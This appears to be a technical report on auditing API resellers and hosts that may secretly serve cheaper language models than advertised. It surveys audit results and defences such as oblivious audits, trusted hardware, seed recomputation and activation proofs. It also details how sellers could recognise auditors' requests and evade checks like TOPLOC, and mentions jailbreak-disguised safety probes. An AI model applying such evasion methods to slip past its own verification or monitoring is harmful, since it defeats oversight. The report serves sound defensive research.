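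An endpoint can also fail an audit because the reference is outdated. *KBF* retested 11 of its own reference endpoints after 179 days, and the rate at which GLM-5 contradicted its stored answers had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. An auditor still using the old reference could have accused an honest relay of substitution.

### Ordinary hosts of open-weight models

Audits of hosts that run open-weight models show that a difference between endpoints may not mean they run different models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* requested one such model from different OpenRouter hosts, asked each for random numbers or strings, and compared the hosts in pairs. The test distinguished the hosts in 14 of 15 pairs. Six hosts form 15 pairs, so if only one host had differed from the rest, the test would have found just five differences. The researchers attribute the results to compression and low-level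 software, so nearly every host can look different from the others while running the same model.

*API-TAIL* was designed to ignore such differences, and its results are much more reassuring. It covered 26 ordinary endpoints on OpenRouter, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B. The team repeatedly drew batches of 200 answers from each endpoint, and the test flagged at most 6.9 percent of any endpoint's batches.

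Tests of 17 Qwen endpoints found evidence against substantial substitution at these hosts. No endpoint failed more than 0.2 percent of long-answer batches, whereas one that used a third-party copy of the older Qwen release for one request in ten would have failed 69 percent. Only short answers can reveal the copy of that release on the developer's platform. No endpoint failed more than 3.5 percent of short-answer batches, compared with the 42 percent expected if that copy had answered one request in ten.

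The researchers classed the 26 endpoints as honest before the test, so the results don't provide a substitution rate. They had set aside ten others that used heavily compressed weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Both models are also fairly cheap, so their hosts have less to gain from a swap than a seller of Claude Opus does.

### Why there is no market-wide rate

The headline figures range from almost none to nearly all because the audits counted different things.

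| Audit | Sample | Result | Meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models | 11 flagged (35%) | Text differs from the released weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | 11 flagged (46%) | Closest fingerprint is another model's |
| *KBF*, 2026 | 42 endpoints at 11 relays | 12 flagged (29%) | Too many factual answers differ |
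| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026 | One model, hosts compared in pairs | 14 of 15 pairs flagged (93%) | The two hosts' outputs differ |
| *API-TAIL*, 2026 | 26 endpoints classed as honest beforehand | At most 6.9% of batches per endpoint | Too many highly atypical answers |

BazaarLink, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, reports a lower figure of 10 in 171 endpoints. This is weak evidence unless an independent audit confirms it.

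None of the samples represents the market. Zhang and colleagues picked popular resellers from those they found through academic code, which leaves out sellers that serve mainly programmers or companies. The 24 endpoints belong to only three businesses, with mismatch rates of 25, 50 and 63 percent. Endpoints at the same business may share suppliers and software, so they provide much less information than 24 independent sellers would.

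The overall share of flagged endpoints depends just as much on which models an audit tests. Claude made up half of *KBF*'s sample, and 29 percent of all endpoints were flagged. If Claude had made up a tenth of the sample and the rate for each model had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 13 percent.

The share of endpoints that substitute models can also differ from the share of requests affected. One busy relay may handle more traffic than a hundred small ones, and an endpoint that replaces one answer in ten counts the same as one that replaces them all. None of these audits had all three things needed to estimate how often customers get the wrong model: a list of sellers with their traffic, a random sample from that list, and an estimate of ρ for each endpoint.

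The results also go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues finished testing in December 2025, and newer models with different prices have since replaced the ones they tested.

### How covert were the audits?

Most of these audits used requests that a seller could have recognized as tests, so they were not fully covert even if the buyer never announced a test.

Zhang and colleagues sent public benchmark questions in standard templates and with fixed settings. For three of the models, the medical and legal tests alone came to (1,273 + 571) × 3 = 5,532 requests per endpoint. The safety tests added 150 harmful requests, each disguised in four ways that researchers commonly use to bypass a model's safeguards. LLMmap's eight questions are also public. Resellers might have recognized such requests as tests, but these resellers have many academic customers, so benchmark questions would not necessarily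 have identified the sender as an auditor.

The gateway study's requests were easier to recognize. Each request in its identity test began by telling the model that it was "a meticulous reasoning engine" and asked for the same two named fields in the reply, so a gateway could have caught them all with one text search. The 25-turn conversations followed their own fixed script. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* repeatedly asked for random strings, which few customers do.

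*KBF* used harmless questions and prepared a new set for each model, so a relay couldn't download a list of them. But its standard requests were lists of fill-in-the-blank questions on one subject, and it tested its more natural formats on known models.

*API-TAIL* came closest to a customer's behavior in its long-answer audits, which used real conversations and default settings. The team still collected an average of several thousand answers per endpoint, far more than a small customer would request.

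In the medical studies, researchers asked doctors afterward whether they had suspected a test visit. None of these audits included a similar check, so we don't know how many sellers noticed they were being tested. Some resellers now use badges to advertise that their models have passed verification, and public sites offer automated tests of relays. Both give a dishonest seller a reason to learn what the standard probes look like.

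If resellers can recognize a test, its passes are less reliable, but its failures are not. A dishonest reseller can pass by sending the test to the genuine model, while an honest one has no reason to fail on purpose. For example, the 30 relay endpoints that *KBF* did not flag may have served the advertised model to every customer, or only to those who sent lists of obscure questions.

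## What recognition by the provider does to an audit

A covert audit can fail completely if the seller can tell which requests come from the auditor. The seller answers those with the claimed model, gives everyone else the substitute, and passes. Volkswagen did much the same with emissions tests, and Uber with ride requests from regulators. A reseller needs no special equipment to do this, because its software already reads each request before choosing where to send it.

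Better statistics can't detect substitution when the seller recognizes the auditor's requests and answers them with the claimed model. Richer data doesn't help either, because the seller can return that model's genuine log-probabilities along with its text, as Cai and colleagues point out.

### What can give a test away

Researchers have described several clues that a seller could use to recognize an audit. The simplest is a known prompt. Cai and colleagues describe a seller that checks requests against published benchmarks and common identity questions. They also suggest that a seller who mixes two models might send more answers from the genuine one when an account repeats its prompts. Unusual settings, such as the fixed temperature and 30-token limit in some published tests, could also expose an auditor. Zhu and colleagues let the seller's choice of model depend on the account's past requests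 as well as the current one, so an account's history may reveal an auditor even when the current request looks ordinary.

Miao and colleagues add that the customer's price tier and the system's load may also decide which model answers. These factors matter even if the seller never looks for tests. A relay that switches to a cheaper model only when busy will pass an audit run at a quiet time, and the auditor will underestimate the substitution rate just as if the relay had recognized the test.

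### How recognition hides substitution

Let *h* be the share of the auditor's requests that the seller recognizes and answers with the claimed model. The seller treats the remaining share, 1 − *h*, like any other traffic and gives a fraction ρ of it to the substitute. The substitution rate that the auditor sees is therefore

ρ(1 − *h*).

If ρ is 0.25 and the seller recognizes 60 percent of the test requests, the auditor sees a rate of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

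*API-TAIL*'s results show how much power an audit loses this way. The table uses the paper's figures for audits of 200 long answers in which a third-party copy of an older Qwen release replaced Qwen3.8-27B. The last column assumes that 30 percent of the endpoints in a market substitute at ρ = 0.25 and the rest do not substitute.

| Share of test requests recognized (*h*) | Rate the auditor sees | Power | Substituting endpoints among those that pass |
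|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 69% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 19% | 26% |
| 1 | 0 | No more than the false-alarm rate, at most 0.2% | 30% |

If the provider doesn't recognize any of the test purchases, a pass is strong evidence that the endpoint isn't substituting at this rate. But a pass is no evidence of this when the provider recognizes every test purchase, because the share of dishonest endpoints is then the same among those that pass as in the whole market.

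The calculation assumes that the seller recognizes each request independently, and that recognition is unrelated to how revealing the substitute's answer would be. The first assumption fails if the seller judges whole accounts. Suppose all 200 requests come from one account, which the seller has a 60 percent chance of recognizing. The power is then 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 0.2, or about 39 percent, instead of 69. If the auditor spreads the requests over four accounts and the seller recognizes each independently, the chance that it recognizes all four is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. But if the accounts run the same script, a seller that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

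Tests that use the whole set of answers lose more power. RUT and the MMD test measure an effect that shrinks with the square of the substitution rate, so at *h* = 0.8 they need about 25 times as many requests to regain the same power.

*AgentProv*, the test based on which tools a model chooses, provides a second example. The paper reports results for different mixtures of genuine and substitute answers. The test stopped flagging GPT-5.4-mini sold as GPT-5.4 when 40 percent of the answers were genuine, and GPT-4o-mini sold as GPT-4o at 50 percent. These thresholds are approximate because the paper reports only one decision for each mixture. Even so, a seller who substituted the model for every customer could probably pass by recognizing about half of the auditor's requests.

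A seller who recognizes tests pays for the real model on perhaps 500 of the audit's 1,000 requests and on none of its customers' requests. *AgentProv* argues that mixing brings a seller little benefit because it has to pay for the real model so often, but that argument applies to sellers who mix at random.

Recognition also distorts estimates of ρ. Miao and colleagues estimate the substitute's share of the answers with a method that assumes every request has the same chance of going to the substitute. They acknowledge that selective routing can make the rate on audited traffic differ from the rate on ordinary traffic. An auditor could correctly measure a rate of 10% on its own requests while customers were getting the substitute 25% of the time.

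### Why the seller can afford to guess

The seller doesn't need to be good at recognizing tests, because when it mistakes a customer for a tester, it loses only what it would have saved on that request. The customer gets the model they paid for. Volkswagen's mistakes were more serious, because they put extra strain on parts in customers' cars.

Suppose the seller wrongly suspects a fraction *f* of ordinary requests. If the claimed model costs it *c* per request and the substitute costs *s*, its average saving per request falls by a fraction *f*, from ρ(*c* − *s*) to (1 − *f*)ρ(*c* − *s*), or by somewhat more if the requests it suspects are longer than average. At the list prices given earlier, a seller that answers a quarter of its GPT-6 Sol requests with GPT-6 Luna saves about $2.38 per million output tokens. If it wrongly suspects one customer request in ten, it still saves $2.14.

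Such a seller can hide most of its substitution from an auditor even if it is wrong almost every time it suspects a test. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an auditor, and the seller's filter flags 90 percent of the auditor's requests and 5 percent of everyone else's. For each test request it flags, it also flags about 555 ordinary ones, so more than 99 percent of flagged requests are not tests. Yet the seller keeps 95 percent of its savings, and the substitution rate the auditor sees drops from 0.25 to 0.025.

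How many tests a seller can recognize at a given cost depends on how much test requests differ from ordinary ones. Total variation distance, δ, which Chauvin and colleagues used to compare answers, can measure this difference too. It can also be defined as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here an outcome is a request, including everything the seller can observe about it. If *T*(*A*) is the probability that a test request belongs to a set *A*, and *O*(*A*) is the probability that an ordinary request does, then

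δ = the largest value of |*T*(*A*) − *O*(*A*)| over all sets *A*.

A filter divides requests into those it flags and those it doesn't. If *A* is the set it flags, then *T*(*A*) is *h* and *O*(*A*) is *f*. The gap between them can't exceed δ, so

*h* ≤ *f* + δ.

The same limit applies to the auditor's error. If the seller mistakes some customers for auditors, ordinary customers get the substitute at a rate of ρ(1 − *f*), while the auditor sees ρ(1 − *h*). The difference is ρ(*h* − *f*), which is at most ρδ. With ρ = 0.25 and δ = 0.10, the auditor's figure is at most 2.5 percentage points too low, whatever filter the seller uses. If test requests followed exactly the same distribution as customers' requests, δ would be 0, and the auditor would see the same rate as the customers. But δ is 1 for a test that asks only a question no customer ever asks, and the seller can then recognize every test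 request without suspecting any customers.

The seller often can't reach the limit. Suppose 20 percent of ordinary requests and 10 percent of test requests contain computer code, and the two kinds of request are otherwise identical. Then δ is 0.10. The seller could flag every request without code, which gives *h* = 0.90 but also *f* = 0.80, so it would lose most of its savings. To keep *f* at 5 percent, it could flag one in 16 requests without code, but it would then recognize only 5.6 percent of the tests.

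An auditor can't calculate δ, because only the seller knows what its ordinary traffic looks like. But the auditor can show that δ is too large by using another AI model as a trial filter. If the model flags 40 percent of the planned test requests and 10 percent of real ones, δ between those two collections is at least 0.30. If the model fails to detect the test requests, a seller with better data might still recognize them.

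### How small differences add up

The bound above applies to a single request, but a seller that looks at a whole account can combine many weak clues. In the example with computer code, one request reveals very little, but an account with 200 requests reveals a lot. The table shows what happens if the seller flags every account with at most a certain number of code requests.

| Requests in the account | Seller flags accounts with | Ordinary accounts flagged (*f*) | Test accounts flagged (*h*) |
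|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No code requests | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | At most 1 | 38% | 74% |
| 50 | At most 7 | 19% | 88% |
| 200 | At most 29 | 3% | 98% |

An ordinary account with 200 requests contains 40 code requests on average, and a test account contains 20. Chance rarely produces a gap that large, so the seller can recognize nearly every test account while suspecting few customers. Even if δ is only 0.01 per request, the distance between whole accounts of 200 independent requests could be as high as 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.87. The distance comes much closer to that limit when test requests contain a rare but unmistakable oddity than when they differ slightly in a common feature.

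Sending more requests increases both the power of the test and the risk of recognition. In *API-TAIL*'s long-answer audits, going from 200 to 400 requests raises the power at ρ = 0.10 from 69 to 93 percent. But if the seller recognized half of the requests in the larger audit and none in the smaller one, the auditor would see a rate of only 0.05 in the larger audit. Its power would then be 30 percent, compared with 69 percent for the smaller audit, at twice the cost.

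The table probably makes recognition look easier than it is, because it assumes that all customers send the same mix of requests, when real customers vary widely. If a third of them never send code, an account with little code is not unusual, and the seller's rule would flag all of those customers. A test account therefore has to resemble some plausible customer, not the average one.

The seller also has to answer early requests before it has seen later ones. If it recognizes an auditor's account at the fiftieth request, the auditor has already collected 49 answers as an ordinary customer. The seller could avoid this by giving every new account the claimed model for a while, but it would then lose its savings on new customers during that period.

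### How existing tests hold up

Zhu and colleagues designed RUT to be hard for sellers to recognize. They rate it as robust against adversarial sellers, unlike the MMD test, identity questions and benchmarks, because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. That makes recognition harder, but the sellers in their experiments chose at random which requests to give to the substitute. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested RUT against a seller who knows the method.

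Such a seller might not need to recognize the auditor. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it could route any prompt to the real model if the substitute's answer would probably look unusual. If that happens on one prompt in five, and the seller can predict which, it could use the substitute for the other four fifths of requests and still look nearly honest. The seller would then treat the auditor and customers alike, with ρ = 0.80, so neither the ρ(1 − *h*) formula nor a better disguise would reveal the substitution. Accurate predictions would have to cost the seller less than it saves by substituting, and nobody has shown that they can. *API-TAIL* does not answer this question either, because its simulated sellers also substitute at random.

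The test by Miao and colleagues has some protection against partial recognition. It calculates a p-value for each of its five multiple-choice questions and combines them with a formula that gives great weight to very small values:

*T* = average of tan[π(0.5 − *p*)] over the five questions.

A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0, while 0.0001, the smallest value the test allows, contributes about 3,183. If a relay recognizes four of the questions and answers them with the real model, giving p-values of 0.5, but misses the fifth, which gives 0.0001, then *T* is about 637. This corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005, so the relay fails. But all five questions ask for a choice from a short list, and each arrives 50 times, so a relay that can recognize four of them can probably recognize the fifth. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* is even more vulnerable to recognition, because each of its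 audits repeats a single request for random numbers or strings.

To simulate a seller who imitates the claimed model, *AgentProv* trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's answers to 48 of the test's tool-choice tasks. The small model passed on those 48 tasks (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 tasks it had not seen (p = 0.013). A seller who knows a test's questions in advance may therefore be able to pass without recognizing the auditor or paying for the real model. *AgentProv* also concludes that if a seller recognizes the tasks and exactly reproduces the real model's pattern of answers, the test can't detect this on any task the seller has prepared for.

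Recognition would weaken even a check that never misjudged an answer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework in which servers prove how they computed their answers, the auditor poses as a normal user and sends random queries. The framework assumes that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10 percent of queries. At 10 percent, 50 perfectly checked requests would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one violation. If the server recognized 80 percent of the auditor's requests and answered those honestly, the rate would fall to 2 percent and the chance to 64 percent. The 10 percent assumption therefore has to hold for the auditor's requests, not just for the server's traffic as a whole.

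Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-based method can reliably catch a determined seller across all models and services. None of the newer text-based tests has overturned that conclusion. The published power figures for these tests are all for sellers who treat auditors and customers alike.

### Public tests and verification badges

Publishing a test's design can help sellers recognize it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and the endpoints serving them, describes its speed tests in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It runs them every six hours and includes single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens. These details help developers interpret the results, but a host can also use them to predict roughly what requests will arrive and how often.

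Artificial Analysis's speed tests don't check a model's identity, but in August 2026 the company launched an index that compares hosted open-weight models with copies it runs itself. It presents the index as a way for developers to choose hosts by accuracy as well as price and speed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A good score can therefore bring in customers, which gives a host a reason to treat the company's requests especially well. Public rankings generally have this weakness, and it isn't evidence that any host does so. A score shows how well the endpoint performed for Artificial Analysis, so other customers can rely on it only if the host couldn't tell the company's requests from theirs.

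The verification badges and public testing sites that Zhang and colleagues found have a similar weakness. Anyone can use the sites, so a seller can test its own endpoint, adjust it, and test again until it passes.

The seller may not have to adjust anything. If a test catches a certain substitution 69 percent of the time, a seller making that substitution has an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.69⁵) of passing at least one of five independent attempts. A badge that doesn't disclose the failed attempts would be worth very little. Even an honestly earned badge applies only to the day of the test.

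Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a third-party endpoint check it with at least 24 LLMmap queries, then mix a fixed subset of these queries into their work every day or every few thousand requests. This would catch a relay that changes suppliers without taking tests into account. But if many researchers sent the same published questions, a seller would need to recognize only that set to pass all their checks.

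### Are sellers already recognizing tests?

The best evidence would come from sending similar requests at the same times through two groups of accounts, one that looks like an auditor's and one that belongs to ordinary customers. Suppose an endpoint uses the older Qwen model for a quarter of ordinary requests and recognizes every account that looks like an auditor's. With 200 long answers from each group, API-TAIL would flag the endpoint about 98 percent of the time from the customers' answers and almost never from the other group's.

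A single gap of this kind wouldn't prove recognition, because load balancing might have sent the two groups to different servers. The auditor would need to assign prompts to accounts at random and find the same gap repeatedly. Internal documents or former employees could provide more direct proof, as they did for Uber's Greyball. It would also be suspicious if an endpoint began passing a test soon after the test's questions became public but kept failing a version with new questions.

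The published audits of live resellers made no such comparison between accounts, and none contains a clear case of recognition. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, two GPT-5 endpoints resembled a much smaller model when tested with LLMmap's questions, yet did well on the AIME math problems. A seller who recognized only the AIME problems could explain this, but both sets of questions are public, so a seller could have recognized either. Model Equality Testing also rejected the AIME answers from both endpoints, which it should rarely have done if the seller had passed the AIME questions to the official GPT-5 unchanged.

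The other result points the opposite way. The three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed LLMmap and passed Model Equality Testing on AIME, but did badly on the MedQA medical questions. For recognition to explain this, the sellers would have had to prepare for the first two tests but ignore a well-known set of exam questions. A shared technical fault is also possible, since all three endpoints agreed with the official one on almost the same share of MedQA answers, between 49.57 and 49.65 percent. But Zhang and colleagues caution that performance results alone can't establish the cause.

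The audits show that many sellers were not good at recognizing tests. Of the 24 endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested, 11 failed LLMmap's fingerprint check, even though its questions were already public. If those sellers were substituting models, they either weren't looking for this test or didn't recognize it. But the tests ended in December 2025, and sellers may have become better at spotting auditors since.

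## Checks that still work when tests are recognised

A seller that spots test requests can pass an audit by answering them with the claimed model. It can't do this if the auditor instead examines answers that ordinary customers have already received. An auditor can also ask for evidence with every answer, such as a signed report from the hardware, so that recognising a test doesn't help the seller. Customers can check past answers without the seller's help, at least for open-weight models, but the host or the developer has to supply the evidence attached to answers.

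### Scoring requests that customers have already sent

Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a month to a host that sells Qwen3.8-27B, and saves every request and answer. At the end of the month, it picks 200 at random and scores the answers with its own copy of the model. It can use *API-TAIL*'s test, which needs only the finished text and the claimed model's weights. If *API-TAIL*'s results carry over to the company's prompts, the check would be as powerful as a purchased audit of 200 long answers that the host didn't recognize.

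Nobody had decided which requests to check when the host answered them, so the host could not tell which ones would be sampled. It might still suspect some of the company's requests and answer those honestly. But it would suspect the same share of the sampled requests as of the others, so the sample shows the substitution rate across all the company's requests. The sample also covers the whole month, while a purchased audit covers only the days it ran. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes in one period may not stay consistent afterwards.

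The saved record has to include everything that shaped the answer: standing instructions, earlier messages, the list of tools and the settings. If anything is missing, the local copy scores the answer against a different conversation, and an answer from the genuine model can look suspicious. The company also has to recalibrate the threshold for its own mix of prompts, as in a purchased audit.

A customer in a dispute with a host could pick the worst answers or edit them. To rule out both, the customer can publish a hash of the month's records and then select the sample using a number that nobody controls, such as the next public lottery draw. But the hash can't expose records that the customer faked before publishing it.

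Small customers may not have 200 answers to score, so a consumer group or another trusted body could pool answers from several of them. Pooling works badly if the seller treats customers differently. Suppose one customer in five gets a third-party copy of the previous Qwen release for a quarter of requests, and the rest never do. The average share of substituted requests, ρ, is then 0.05. At *API-TAIL*'s detection rates, a pooled sample of 200 long answers would detect the substitution 19 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for 200 long answers from one affected customer.

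People often join such a pool because they already suspect substitution, so its results can't show how common substitution is among all customers. If the seller knows who has joined, it could also serve those accounts the claimed model and keep substituting for everyone else. The pool can avoid this by asking new members for their records from the month before they joined.

Privacy is a harder problem because business requests contain contracts, unreleased code and details about clients who never agreed to share them with an auditor. For an open-weight model, customers can run the scoring software themselves and send the pool only numbers. *API-TAIL* fits one temperature to the whole batch, so each customer would report every answer's score at each of the 151 temperatures it tries. The pool could then fit the temperature without seeing any text, but it would have to trust the customers' software,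 and each customer would need a machine that can run the model.

Customers can also leave out sensitive requests, as long as they set the exclusion rule before drawing the sample. If the seller picks models by request content, however, it may be substituting on the excluded requests, and the check would miss this.

None of these checks works well for Claude or GPT, because customers don't have the weights. They could send the sampled prompts to the developer and compare the answers, but many use a reseller because they can't open an account with the developer. This would also expose private prompts to another company. And customers usually have only one answer to each prompt, while Model Equality Testing uses about ten.

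### Hiding the audited questions in a larger set

Regulators often can't keep an audit secret. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam ads it found. The library then appeared to the regulators to be free of scam ads, and Meta avoided the cost of checking every ad.

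The paper, published in August 2026, designs an audit for a provider that knows it is being audited. It covers classifiers that answer yes or no, for example on whether someone will repay a loan. The regulator measures the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a yes, and the provider fails if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. A dishonest provider can override individual answers to shrink the gap. In an audit of 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two can shrink the gap by a full point.

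To catch such changes, the auditor mixes in hidden verification queries, or canaries, to which it already knows the model's answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier through the provider's public service. If the provider returns a different answer to a canary, the auditor detects the change.

Suppose 20 of the 400 queries are canaries and the provider alters two answers at random. The chance that both alterations miss the canaries is (380/400) × (379/399), or about 90.2 percent, so the auditor catches the provider about 9.8 percent of the time. (The paper's simpler formula gives 9.5 percent.) To catch the provider 95 percent of the time, the auditor would need 311 canaries. But if the provider had to alter 40 answers, the auditor would catch it about 88 percent of the time with only 20 canaries.

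Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force the provider to alter more answers:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which stops it from changing any answer later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the provider which entries the auditor reads.

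Suppose the provider holds three answers, 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to retrieve the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0 and 1 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the results, which it can do without decrypting anything. The total is the third answer, 1, in encrypted form, and only the auditor can read it. In the paper's tests, a query took about a millisecond on a small database and 3.6 seconds on an 8-gigabyte one.

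The provider doesn't know which answers count, so it has to reduce the gap between groups across the whole candidate set. In one experiment on data about criminal defendants, the provider had to hide half of a 16.4-point gap between racial groups. It had to alter 39 of 1,389 answers when it knew which questions were audited and, according to the paper, 156 of 2,778 when it didn't. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching it was 68 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second.

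The figure of 156 assumes that the provider removes the whole gap to be safe. It could instead make about 78 alterations, removing only the half it needs to hide, and have a roughly even chance of passing. It would then alter 2.8 percent of the answers, the same share as in the open audit, so each canary would be no more likely to catch it than in that audit. The paper's main theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass reliably, but doesn't prove that a provider making fewer would fail.

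Text models pose two further problems. A language model can give many different answers to the same question without any tampering, so a changed canary is harder to spot than it is with a classifier, which gives only one. The reseller also knows that the whole candidate set belongs to an audit, even if it can't tell which answers the auditor will read, so it can pass by using the claimed model for the entire set.

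Canaries still work if their known answers come from ordinary customers. An auditor could add prompts that customers sent last month to the candidate set, then test whether the customers' answers and the audit's answers come from the same distribution. If the seller used the claimed model only for the audit, the two sets of answers would differ. The test needs enough answers to show a statistical difference, because a single mismatch would not prove substitution.

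### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't inspect or change. In a process called attestation, the processor measures the software it loads there and signs a report of the result. Customers can demand this report on every connection, so the host gains nothing by knowing which customers are testers.

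Cai and colleagues built such an endpoint, and its report covers the weights through a series of checks. The processor starts a sealed virtual machine and measures its operating system. A startup program then checks the disk, which holds the inference software. That software hashes the model's weights and checks that the hash matches the model's name. It also creates an encryption key, which lets customers confirm they are connected to the sealed machine and stops the host from interfering with the traffic.

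Outsiders can't tell what the measured program does unless they can read the inference software. Anyone can compute the right hash for an open-weight model, but customers of a proprietary model can confirm only that its name always refers to the same weights.

Sealing the machine slowed it only slightly when it was busy. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 concurrent requests, sealing cut throughput from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 2.88 percent. With one request at a time, the loss was 15.38 percent. Commercial hosts serve many customers at once, so their loss would be closer to the lower figure, though a test of one small model on one chip is weak evidence about large models spread over several. *IMMACULATE* cites a different measurement of about 20 percent on the same type of chip.

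Limited hardware support is a bigger obstacle than speed. *IMMACULATE* points out that only certain Nvidia chips support this feature, and that companies running models on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips would need a costly redesign. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

### Recomputing an answer with the same random numbers

A host can make its answers checkable without special chips. The software draws each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the sampling code can generate the same numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called Token-DiFR, which repeats the host's draws on a trusted copy of the model.

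Most inference software draws a token by adding random noise to each candidate's log-probability and choosing the one with the highest total. The table applies this to the earlier color example at a temperature of 1, with invented noise values.

| Token | Log-probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Red | −1.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Green | −2.30 | 0.3 | −2.00 |

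The host should have returned red. If it returned blue, the token's score is the gap between the two totals, 0.61. Rounding differences between machines change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so an honest host produces few mismatches, and their scores are small. In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

Token-DiFR accepts almost no answer except the one the model actually wrote, whereas a test on text alone has to allow for every answer it might have written. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit copies from genuine ones almost perfectly with 300 tokens. It also detected 8-bit compression within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test RUT could not do reliably.

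The checker needs only one pass through the model for each answer and can run it at any later time. Customers could therefore save their seeds with their answers and have a random sample checked later. But if only auditors set a seed, hosts can recognise them by it. To prevent this, hosts would have to use a known seed for every request, or enough customers would have to set one routinely.

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so anyone can use the method today on an open-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could serve the right model only at temperature 0. When the host won't share seeds, they suggest measuring how likely the claimed model was to write the text. This needed about five to ten times as many samples as the check with shared seeds to detect some faults, including compression. A host could also defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed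 model until the average likelihood looked right.

Token-DiFR is less sensitive when the checker's hardware differs from the host's. For one Qwen model, allowing for several types of chip made it hard to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The researchers also haven't tested it on speculative decoding, a common technique where a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

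### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

A host can also send evidence from inside the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the numbers a model computes before choosing a token. After every 32 tokens, the host packs the 128 largest values from the model's last layer into a 258-byte proof. A 400-token answer needs about 3 kilobytes of proofs. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

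A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the resulting values with the proof. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and further digits, which give its exact value. The proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart. In tests with different chips and software, honest answers had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Checking with a different model produced at least 125, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

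*TOPLOC* made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues describe how a host could evade it by writing the answer with a small model and then running the finished text through the claimed model to produce a valid proof. This could save the host money. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed a similar fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, argue that it saves nothing because the host still has to run the claimed model, but they also report that a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the claimed one and the extra pass costs a quarter as much, the host saves 65 percent.

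Token-DiFR would catch this trick because it checks how the host chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check where the stakes are high. Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens, and it sends 25 to 75 percent less data than *TOPLOC* for the same accuracy.

*TOPLOC* has already been used outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on text generated by other people's computers. Validators check the TOPLOC proofs up to 100 times as fast as those computers generate the text, and they can save more time by checking only a random sample. The computers' owners are rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work. Since they don't know which answers the validators will check, they have a reason to be honest on all of them.

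*IMMACULATE* applies the same idea to cryptographic proofs, which don't require the host to reveal its weights. Proving every answer would be impractical. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about six weeks of computing to create and validate the proof for a single 2,000-token answer. *IMMACULATE* instead has the host commit to its model in advance, record its calculations as it answers, and prove only a small sample of answers that the auditor picks afterwards. If the host cheats on a tenth of requests and the proof of a cheated answer exposes it only 1 percent of the time, about 3,000 proofs give a 95 percent chance of catching the host. The prototype slowed the service by about 1 percent.

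As designed, *IMMACULATE* still relies on disguised requests. The auditor could avoid this by demanding proofs for randomly chosen requests from real customers, with the customers' permission.

### Resold Claude and GPT need proof from the developer

A relay that sells access to Claude has no model weights to measure and no activations to record. It could run its software on trusted hardware, but the attestation report would show only that the relay's program forwarded a request, not where the request went. Proof of which model answered has to come from the developer, in a form the buyer can still verify after it passes through the relay.

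A digital signature can reveal a substitution even when the relay recognises tests. The developer hashes the request it received and the answer it gave, then signs the hashes with a private key. The customer checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the customer asked for Opus and the relay changed the request to Sonnet, the signed hash won't match the customer's request. If the relay used another company's model, it will have no valid signature to pass on.

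*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes such a scheme and tests it in a prototype. Relays often reformat requests or add harmless fields, which would break a signature over the exact text. *AEX* therefore lets the customer list the fields that must arrive unchanged, such as the model name, the messages and the standing instructions. The signature also covers listed fields that the customer left empty, so a relay can't add its own instructions there unnoticed. A random number in each request helps the customer detect when a relay reuses an old signed answer. The customer can also mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error.

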